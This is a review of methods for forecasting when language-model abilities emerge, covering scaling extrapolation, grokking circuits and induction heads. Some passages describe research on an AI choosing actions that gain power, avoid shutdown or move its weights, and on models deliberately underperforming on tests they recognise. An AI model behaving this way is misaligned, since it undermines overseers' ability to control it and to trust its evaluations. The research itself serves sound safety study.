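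The best evidence comes from forecasts published in May 2024, before the results were known, so the formula could not have been adjusted to fit them. By September, developers had released 20 more models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the four emergent tasks held up well for these models.

But the method needs some models that already do better than chance. If every model fails, there is no curve to fit, whereas fine-tuning can still provide one. The method also assumes that the new ability rises and falls with the abilities that common benchmarks measure. A skill that a developer specifically trained for, or that depends on something outside those benchmarks, could break this pattern.

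### Forecasting rare outputs

Even after training ends, a developer may want to know whether a model will do something in use that it never did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the probability p that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour. Usually p is tiny, but among more queries the highest value of p tends to be larger. They convert each probability into a score,

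ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. The method extrapolates by shrinking the exponent by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

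Jones and colleagues first applied this to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their experiments, they extrapolated to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

The researchers then tested behaviour closer to strategic conduct. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which would gain power, avoid a shutdown or move the model's weights to another location. They tried to predict how often a system prompt would make the model favour that action, using only samples in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts, based on the highest scores, were typically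 off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The two methods were much closer when predicting the highest probability, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

This experiment measures what the model is inclined to choose, not whether it could carry out a plan. The questions were artificial, and Jones and colleagues warn that the model might act differently in an open-ended situation. Their method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the queries the model receives in deployment. Adaptive attackers or new uses could make that assumption false.

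### How reliable the forecasts have been

Many benchmark scores change too irregularly to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

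Small changes in method can also alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and found different patterns on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, rose and fell in one group's models but improved steadily in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even change which of two training datasets looked better.

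A forecast from small models can fail because those models were trained with poorly chosen settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they found no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they could predict the loss of larger models accurately. They also report that models with the same loss have similar abilities only if they were trained on the same data. This limits the fine-tuning method, which uses loss to compare models.

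On some benchmarks, the scores that models can reach with a given amount of training compute have been fairly stable from one generation to the next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, they estimated a score that 98 per cent of models would not exceed, then checked it against models released over the following few months. On four benchmarks, the share of later models at or below that score stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. But the check covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used, so it doesn't show whether the method would correctly predict the scores of larger models.

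Mathematics was much less stable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest models in their data. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed nearly all of this rise. Much of the difference seems to come from training done after pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Pretrained models were already close to the best later scores on knowledge tests but far below them in mathematics.

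Reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, were especially hard to forecast. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares methods for predicting capability from models' written answers on tests that have become too easy. It reports that predictions failed when reasoning models appeared in early 2025, and that judges from before that time underestimated them. Most of the methods also became less accurate as a new model's abilities moved further beyond those of the models used for calibration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale and extends the trend, notes that every model to set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The earlier trend may no longer hold.

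Pimpale's team compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the performance of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a combined benchmark score, then used that score to predict the result on a particular test. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for a forecast made directly from training compute. Release date probably works well because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as compute, but a developer cannot use it to identify which change in training will produce a new ability.

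A forecast also depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, with a simple set of tools, while the best public system using the same model solved 62 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the two levels of effort, but did not account for models spending more computation on each answer.

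All these methods assume that test results show what a model can do. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, the forecast starts from data that understate its ability, and more samples of the same behaviour will not correct the error. Fine-tuning might help, because training on correct answers could reveal an ability that a model was hiding, but Snell's team did not test this.

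### Using these methods for social abilities

Researchers could try the fine-tuning method on belief tracking now. They could train weak models on different numbers of false-belief stories and forecast when a stronger model would answer correctly without that training. The main danger is that a model might learn the shortcut of always naming the place where the object started, which is correct whenever the character missed the move. Stories in which the character watches the move would expose this, because the correct answer is then the new place. Deception would be harder to study this way because it combines several abilities, and Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may work less well for such tasks.

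PassUntil does not suit a false-belief question with two possible answers, because guessing succeeds half the time. It might work for an open-ended task, such as getting another model to reveal a password, if guesses almost never succeed. Researchers would need to grade up to 100,000 attempts automatically.

Forecasting from public models' scores is probably the easiest method to apply, and researchers have come close to applying it to belief tracking. One of the four stable benchmarks in Zhang's study was MuSR, which consists of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. A third of its subject matter is object placements, where the model must work out where a character would look for something. *MuSR* (2023) reports a test of a method designed for theory of mind on these stories. But Zhang's team forecast the overall score, which also covers murder mysteries and assigning people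 to tasks, so the result provides little evidence about belief tracking in particular.

Jones and colleagues came closest to forecasting strategic behaviour, with their questions about power and shutdown, but they studied the choices of a finished model rather than when an ability appears. None of these studies' main experiments forecast when models would pass false-belief tests or become able to deceive someone. For belief tracking, at least, the stories and public models needed to make such a forecast already exist. Until someone makes one, finding a circuit that forms before a model passes those tests will show only that the circuit gives earlier warning than the test score, not that it improves on the best forecast from behaviour.

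## Modular addition: a circuit that grows before test accuracy moves

The clearest evidence that a circuit can form long before a test score changes comes from very small networks that learn modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. If the limit is 113, then 100 + 50 = 37.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table of such equations and tested them on the rest. The inputs represented each number as an unrelated symbol, without indicating, for example, that 5 comes after 4. In the most striking run, on division with a limit of 97, the network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability on the other equations until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly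 all of them right. Power and colleagues called this pattern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later generalises, meaning that it succeeds on examples outside that data.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data made them take 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise. With much more data, training and test scores tended to rise together. On some harder operations, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that this makes forecasting difficult, because a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never do so.

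### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It learned to add by turning the numbers into waves. For each number a, it computes

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk / 113

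These two values give a position on a circle. The whole number k is the wave's frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle as they run from 0 to 113. The attention heads and the feed-forward block then combine the values for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

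This adds the two angles. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results.

A smaller sum shows why it needs more than one frequency. With a limit of 7, 5 + 4 = 2. These are the scores for each possible answer at frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

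| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At the lowest frequency, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score fairly well, but the other two waves cancel that advantage. All three peak together only at the right answer. The problem is much worse with a limit of 113, because a single wave with k = 1 would give the neighbouring answers 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

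To check this account, the researchers removed individual frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss by 70 per cent. Networks in other runs relied on different frequencies, but every network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that learned to generalise used some version of the same method.

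### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could go back through training and track its growth with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output scores, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training equations after the researchers remove those five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorised answers.

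Training fell into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was also a single training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

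The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped, while the memorised answers still interfered with the network's output on unseen pairs. Test performance jumped when weight decay removed the memorised part, after the circuit had formed. Test loss is continuous and it also stayed flat, so a coarse score cannot explain the delay, though it could explain many of the jumps that Schaeffer's team examined.

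However, Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so someone watching a new run would not know which ones to track. They also used the Gini coefficient, which measures how far the network's weights are concentrated in a few frequencies, without needing to know which ones in advance. The coefficient rose only slowly during circuit formation and climbed sharply during cleanup, when test loss was already falling.

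The measures also do not show when the transition will come, and Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general way to predict it. In five runs that differed only in their random seed, the networks had all finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times.

Researchers had to look inside the network to discover what to measure, but they could then calculate restricted and excluded loss from its output scores on the whole table of sums, without reading its internal activity.

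### Why the circuit replaces memorisation

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the answer. Both can get every training example right, but training continues to reduce

total loss = prediction error + (α / 2) × (sum of the squared weights)

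where α sets the strength of weight decay. A network that already gets everything right can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay makes larger weights costly. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces confident answers with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. The memorising circuit is quicker to learn and dominates at first. The computing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, so it gradually takes over.

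Varma and colleagues used a simple simulation of this competition to test whether these conditions were enough to produce grokking. The simulation reproduced grokking when the computing circuit was slower to learn but more efficient than the memorizing circuit. Test loss never fell when the computing circuit was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

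The theory also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorising is the more efficient solution. This is because memorising each extra example requires larger weights, while the computing circuit can handle new examples with the same weights. Varma and colleagues first confirmed that the weights needed for memorising grew with the dataset and those needed for computing did not.

They then predicted an effect they believed nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. A network that has learned to generalise should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. The network did go back to memorising, and test accuracy collapsed once the dataset was below a certain size. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the outcome, as the theory had also predicted.

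The theory allowed but did not require the two circuits to balance near the critical size, which would leave the network with middling accuracy. In 200 runs near that size, at least six clearly ended in this state. Others hovered around middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The researchers made their predictions before they ran the tests, so the results support the explanation more strongly than a good fit to old data would. The explanation is still incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay, as Power's million-step run did. Varma and colleagues suspect that something else in ordinary training also favours efficient circuits.

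Their findings also make an alarm harder to score. A network may lose an ability when its training data change, so a correct warning can become out of date. The runs that hovered for millions of epochs show how long researchers may have to wait before they can count an alarm as false.

### Predicting grokking from the first 400 steps

A network can take so long to grok that it would be useful just to know whether it will. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a sign in the training loss. They trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they filtered out the slow trend in the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations.

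When they plotted these strengths beside the networks' test accuracy after 10,000 steps, the two patterns looked similar. Networks whose loss oscillated in a certain way early in training tended to generalise later. The method takes very little compute and needs no knowledge of the circuit, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate signals.

But the similarity does not amount to a tested alarm. Notsawo and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and their method predicts whether a network will grok, not when. High learning rates could also increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that many one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, the repeated training spikes that Notsawo and colleagues relate to the early oscillations.

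Some of the runs counted as failures may have generalised if training had continued. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a formula for how long grokking usually takes with a given amount of data, and stopped any run that had not generalised within 1,000 steps after the predicted time.

### False alarms in 466 runs

The most demanding test of warning signals for grokking comes from Howe, whose criteria for a forecast are partly based on this work. Howe used 466 runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. The image runs relied on an earlier finding. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that grokking can be induced in tasks involving images, language and molecules.

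In many of Howe's runs, an intervention changed how long the network took to generalise, in some cases by a factor of about 100. Some interventions held the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) constant. The weight norm often changes as a network starts to generalise, so it is an obvious warning signal. Holding it constant shows whether a monitor has detected learning or only something that usually accompanies it.

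Forecasting worked well when the training recipe stayed the same. On the image task, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before generalisation. It raised no false alarms on runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. Howe then fixed the forecaster's settings and tested it on new runs, where it gave a median warning of 18,000 steps. Unlike Nanda's measurements, this was a real forecast, because Howe set the rule before the runs began.

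The same approach failed when Howe fitted forecasters to ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The median warning from the weight norm fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had used background signals such as the weight norm to avoid false alarms, and the interventions broke the link between those signals and generalisation. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when failed runs looked like successful ones.

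Howe partly solved this by combining the simpler probe with a condition on the weight norm. The alarm went off only if the norm was in a range where earlier experiments had shown networks could generalise. Because Howe took this range from those experiments instead of fitting it to the new data, the combined rule still worked when the recipe changed. It gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no successful run. However, thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for images, or vice versa.

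The most worrying result comes from Howe's arithmetic runs, which included networks that had formed the relevant structure but still could not generalise. These blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed before generalising, and no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent. Signs of circuit growth can therefore be a poor alarm, even in the task that provides the clearest example of a circuit growing before test accuracy improves.

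### Signals that need no known circuit

Since most abilities have no known circuit, researchers have also looked for more general signs that a network is reorganising. Howe tested a spectral probe, which summarises patterns in a network's activity without needing the correct answers. It at first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. Howe concluded that the probe had mostly been detecting the interventions rather than the approach of generalisation.

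A better-understood candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can change without making its predictions worse. It is defined by considering all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient, and a slower-changing logarithmic factor is left out. Suppose a network has one weight w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so the weight has more freedom and λ is lower. A low value roughly corresponds to a simpler solution. For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling many nearby weight settings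 and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked this number during ordinary training, without grokking, in a language model with about 3 million parameters. The researchers divided training into five stages at the points where the curve levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common short phrases. In the next two stages it formed a circuit for continuing repeated text. The researchers found no important change in the last stage. A second, smaller model that learned to fit straight-line relationships also went through five stages, four of which they could interpret.

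The method can reveal changes that nobody knew to look for, but it has several weaknesses as a warning. The stages coincided with the changes in structure and behaviour, and Hoogland and colleagues worked out afterwards what each stage meant. The coefficient fell during one stage in which part of the circuit was forming, so a developer could not just wait for it to rise. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes to show up clearly in the curve. Even a timely signal would show only that something in the network was changing, and the developer would still have to find out whether the model was getting better at grammar or at deception.

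The curvature of the loss has given longer warning of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes earlier work by Xu in which curvature rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised. Across 43 runs with widely different learning rates, this lead time grew in proportion to the time to grok raised to the power 1.27, so a run that took ten times as long would have had about 19 times as much warning. Suppressing the training updates involved in the curvature change prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. Curvature seems to be connected to what the network must do to generalise, but these lead times do not show how often it also rises in networks that never generalise.

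Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did measure false alarms. They took 100 training examples and recorded the probability that a network gave to each correct answer as training progressed. Over short stretches of training, they fitted a simple linear rule to the changing spread of these probabilities. When the rule fitted badly, they took this as a sign that the network was entering a transition. They tested several alarm thresholds on 17 new runs, five of which grokked:

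| Alarm goes off when the misfit is | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The signal had an AUROC of about 0.93, so it ranked the runs well. But the researchers' chosen rule, the middle one, raised an alarm in half of the runs that did not grok. The median lead is also very uncertain because there were so few runs, and its 95 per cent interval is 142 to 2,426 steps. In a second set of runs with different random seeds, the same rule missed every network that grokked.

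The method worked best when it used only the network's output probabilities. When Wang and colleagues applied it to internal activity, it raised no alarm in any of four grokking runs. They attribute this failure to the method, which suits single numbers better than long lists of activity values, so the result is not evidence that the internal activity lacked the information needed for a warning.

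Other spectral proposals are harder to compare. Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) found spectral indicators of abrupt changes in four settings but did not report lead times or false-alarm rates. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes measuring how evenly a network's late-layer activity is spread across directions, and argues that a single threshold is stable across tasks and random seeds. Such a threshold would be an advance, but Howe's monitors failed under a harder condition, when someone deliberately changed the training recipe.

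Researchers also disagree about the weight norm. *ILDR* (2026), which favours measuring how cleanly a network separates classes of input, says that the norm usually shifts at or after the transition. Nanda's team saw it start to fall during circuit formation. Wang and colleagues found that the norm helped distinguish networks that would grok from those that would not, but that it did not identify the fragile periods of training that their own signal detected. These findings are compatible if the norm predicts reasonably well whether a network will generalise but predicts the timing poorly.

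### How language-model training differs

Grokking requires a network to see the same limited data many times, whereas a language model in pretraining mostly sees new text. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a small network to add five-digit numbers. The network grokked when they limited it to 700 sums, but when they gave it new sums at every step, training and test loss fell together and it did not grok.

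When the network trained on an unlimited supply of new sums, its loss still fell abruptly as it learned individual digits of the answer. Sudden learning therefore does not require repeated data, but the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, known as grokking, does depend on repetition. Further training on a small dataset repeated many times is closer to the conditions for grokking than pretraining is.

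According to Varma and colleagues, modular addition produces a sharp transition because there is no solution between a memorising one that is learned quickly and a general one that is learned slowly. They expect a language model, by contrast, to learn many circuits, at many different speeds, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other skills. A new circuit might then improve performance gradually, alongside several methods the model already uses.

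Modular addition is also unusually easy to study. Researchers can list every possible question with its correct answer, and the solution uses mathematics they already understand. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand a one-layer network.

The greatest obstacle to early warning may be that a circuit in pretraining could start to improve test loss as soon as it begins to work. In modular addition, memorised answers masked a growing circuit's effect on test accuracy for thousands of epochs, but in pretraining there may be much less to mask it. In that case, a warning would have to come from a component that forms before the rest of the circuit and has little effect on test loss until the other parts are in place.

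## Induction heads: forecasting an ability from an earlier circuit

Language models have an induction circuit that continues repeated text. A model that has read "Mrs Dursley" once becomes more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mrs". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers, and the first usually forms some time before the second. Researchers have used this delay to forecast, for individual training runs, when a model will become able to copy repeated text.

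### How a model continues a repeated phrase

Researchers write the pattern as A B … A → B, where A and B can be any two tokens. The circuit works even on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the model cannot be repeating a memorised phrase.

The first step belongs to a previous-token head. At each position in the text, it copies in information about the token just before. In the text "the cat sat down and the cat", it does this:

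| Position | Token | What the previous-token head records there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | Nothing |
| 2 | cat | "the" came before |
| 3 | sat | "cat" came before |
| 4 | down | "sat" came before |
| 5 | and | "down" came before |
| 6 | the | "and" came before |
| 7 | cat | "the" came before |

An induction head in a later layer performs the second step. At position 7, where the token is "cat", it looks for an earlier position with the record "'cat' came before". It finds position 3 and copies its token, which makes "sat" a more probable next word. Without the records, it could find the earlier "cat" but not the word that followed it. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form this circuit, because the previous-token head must write the records in an earlier layer before the induction head can use them.

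To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score, which runs from 0 to 1. A similar score for previous-token heads measures attention to the token immediately before the current one.

### A sudden change early in training

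Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same narrow window. One-layer models developed neither the increase nor the heads. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Most new abilities are too specialised to have that effect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was better after the change at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It was worse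 at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to build. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing its search with a key at each position, a list of numbers describing what that position holds. In the modified models, each key was a blend of two:

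new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The blend supplies information about the preceding token, so the model no longer needs a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. In a separate test on small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

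The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 checkpoints for them and did not switch off those models' attention heads. They also acknowledge that some broader change, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the induction heads and other forms of in-context learning.

Induction heads appear at the same time as the ability, so watching for them gives little or no early warning. Any useful lead time has to come from the previous-token head.

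### A jump made of gradual parts

It is not obvious why a circuit with only two main steps appears so abruptly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using two-layer models trained on a simple matching task. Each model saw two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the model could not memorise them. For a long time, the model chose between the two labels it had just seen and was right about 50 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

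The researchers studied the circuit with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held part of the network's activity at the values a finished circuit would produce, and watched how the rest developed. They identified three parts the network has to learn: recording the previous token, matching the current token to those records, and copying the answer to the output. The model learned matching or copying fairly smoothly when the other two parts were supplied, and the sudden jump came from learning the parts together.

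A product of three numbers behaves similarly. If a circuit has three parts that multiply, and each is at 30 per cent of full strength, the whole circuit is at only 2.7 per cent. With each part at 50 per cent, it reaches 12.5 per cent, and at 90 per cent it reaches 73 per cent. Early progress on any one part barely changes the output, so at first training does little to improve that part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found something similar in an even simpler model, whose training could be described with 19 quantities. Only three of these, which together make up an induction head, drove the fall in loss.

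This helps explain how an internal signal can rise while behaviour stays flat. It also shows why a finished previous-token head does not guarantee that the ability will follow soon. When Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, the model still learned the task in a sudden jump. The remaining delay also depended on the data, since a greater variety of characters slowed the matching part and a greater variety of labels slowed the copying part.

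Their models also had several heads that learned to do the same thing, and removing even the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This kind of redundancy makes ablation hard to interpret.

### Predicting the date from the training settings

A developer may not need to look inside a model at all to predict when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the date depends mainly on two settings chosen before training begins. These are the batch size B, the number of passages the model sees before each update of its weights, and the context size C, the length of each passage in tokens:

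updates before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent. But each update uses twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 55 per cent more text.

Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The researchers also fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict the other seven. Across five such splits, it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in timing. Model size made no detectable difference to the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Comparing models of different sizes would therefore give no warning of this ability, because even very small two-layer models acquire it at the usual time.

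The training data determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often tokens recurred and how reliably a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. No induction heads formed if either value was too low, and reliability mattered more than frequency.

They also compared internal and behavioural measures during training. A model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences always jumped after its induction score did. But in the model they plotted in detail, the correct token's rank among all possible tokens, a finer behavioural measure, changed at about the same time as the induction score. Most of the apparent delay in that model therefore came from measuring behaviour with a coarse accuracy test, as Schaeffer's team would have predicted.

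The formula is a strong baseline because a developer can use it before spending anything on training. Its weakness is that it predicts the same date for every run with the same settings.

### Thirty runs that differ only by chance

Howe tried to predict the differences that the formula misses, using 45 small models trained on an artificial language. In this language, each token made certain others more likely to come next, and some sequences repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so a model could not succeed by always looking back a fixed number of tokens.

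Thirty runs used two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. In the other 15 runs, the models could not learn to copy. Ten of these runs used the same language without the repeats, and five used one-layer models.

Howe defined the event as a gain, at two evaluations in a row, of at least 2 nats from seeing a random sequence repeated. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. For comparison, Howe tested an alarm based on training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight, and checked whether the slow early improvement in copying predicted the event.

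| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

The previous-token head gave 825 to 1,125 steps of warning, or about 15 per cent of the training needed to reach the event. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well but mostly detected the change as it happened, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps late. Howe had predicted that the circuit would do better on rank correlation alone, and reports that this prediction failed.

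The last row is the most relevant to whether measuring behaviour would have been enough. Copying improved a little before the sudden rise, but the timing of this early improvement did not predict when the rise would come. In this experiment, a continuous behavioural score could not replace examining the model's internals.

The gain is easy to overstate, however. All 30 events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so anyone who had seen a few earlier runs could have made a fairly good guess at the date of the next run's event before that run started. The alarm narrowed this range of 1,750 steps to 300. Howe used the errors from 15 runs to set the 300-step interval, which was meant to contain 90 per cent of events, and it contained all 15 events in the other half of the runs.

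None of the blocked runs set off the alarm. In the ten without repeated text, the highest previous-token score was 0.061, well below the threshold. This surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form anyway and cause false alarms. The heads did not form because the model could predict that language from the current token alone.

### Three blind tests

A rule can fit the runs it was derived from and still fail on new ones, so Howe fixed and published the rule before training new models under different conditions, then scored the forecasts once. The third test used a revised rule.

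| What changed | Events inside the predicted interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The original rule needed revision because it always predicted the event about 975 steps after the alarm. Between the second and third tests, Howe found that halving the learning rate made this gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The changes made in the first two tests happened to leave the pace of learning roughly the same.

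The proportion was much steadier than the number of steps. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to the event, with a range from 74 to 90 per cent. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the revised rule:

time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the forecast is:

- most likely time: 1.19 × 5,000 = 5,950
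- earliest: 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550
- latest: 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800

The original rule would have given an interval from 5,825 to 6,125, so the revised one is about four times as wide. The revised rule is better for slower runs. If the alarm came at step 11,000 because the learning rate was lower, the original rule would predict the event by step 12,125, while the revised rule would predict it at about step 13,090.

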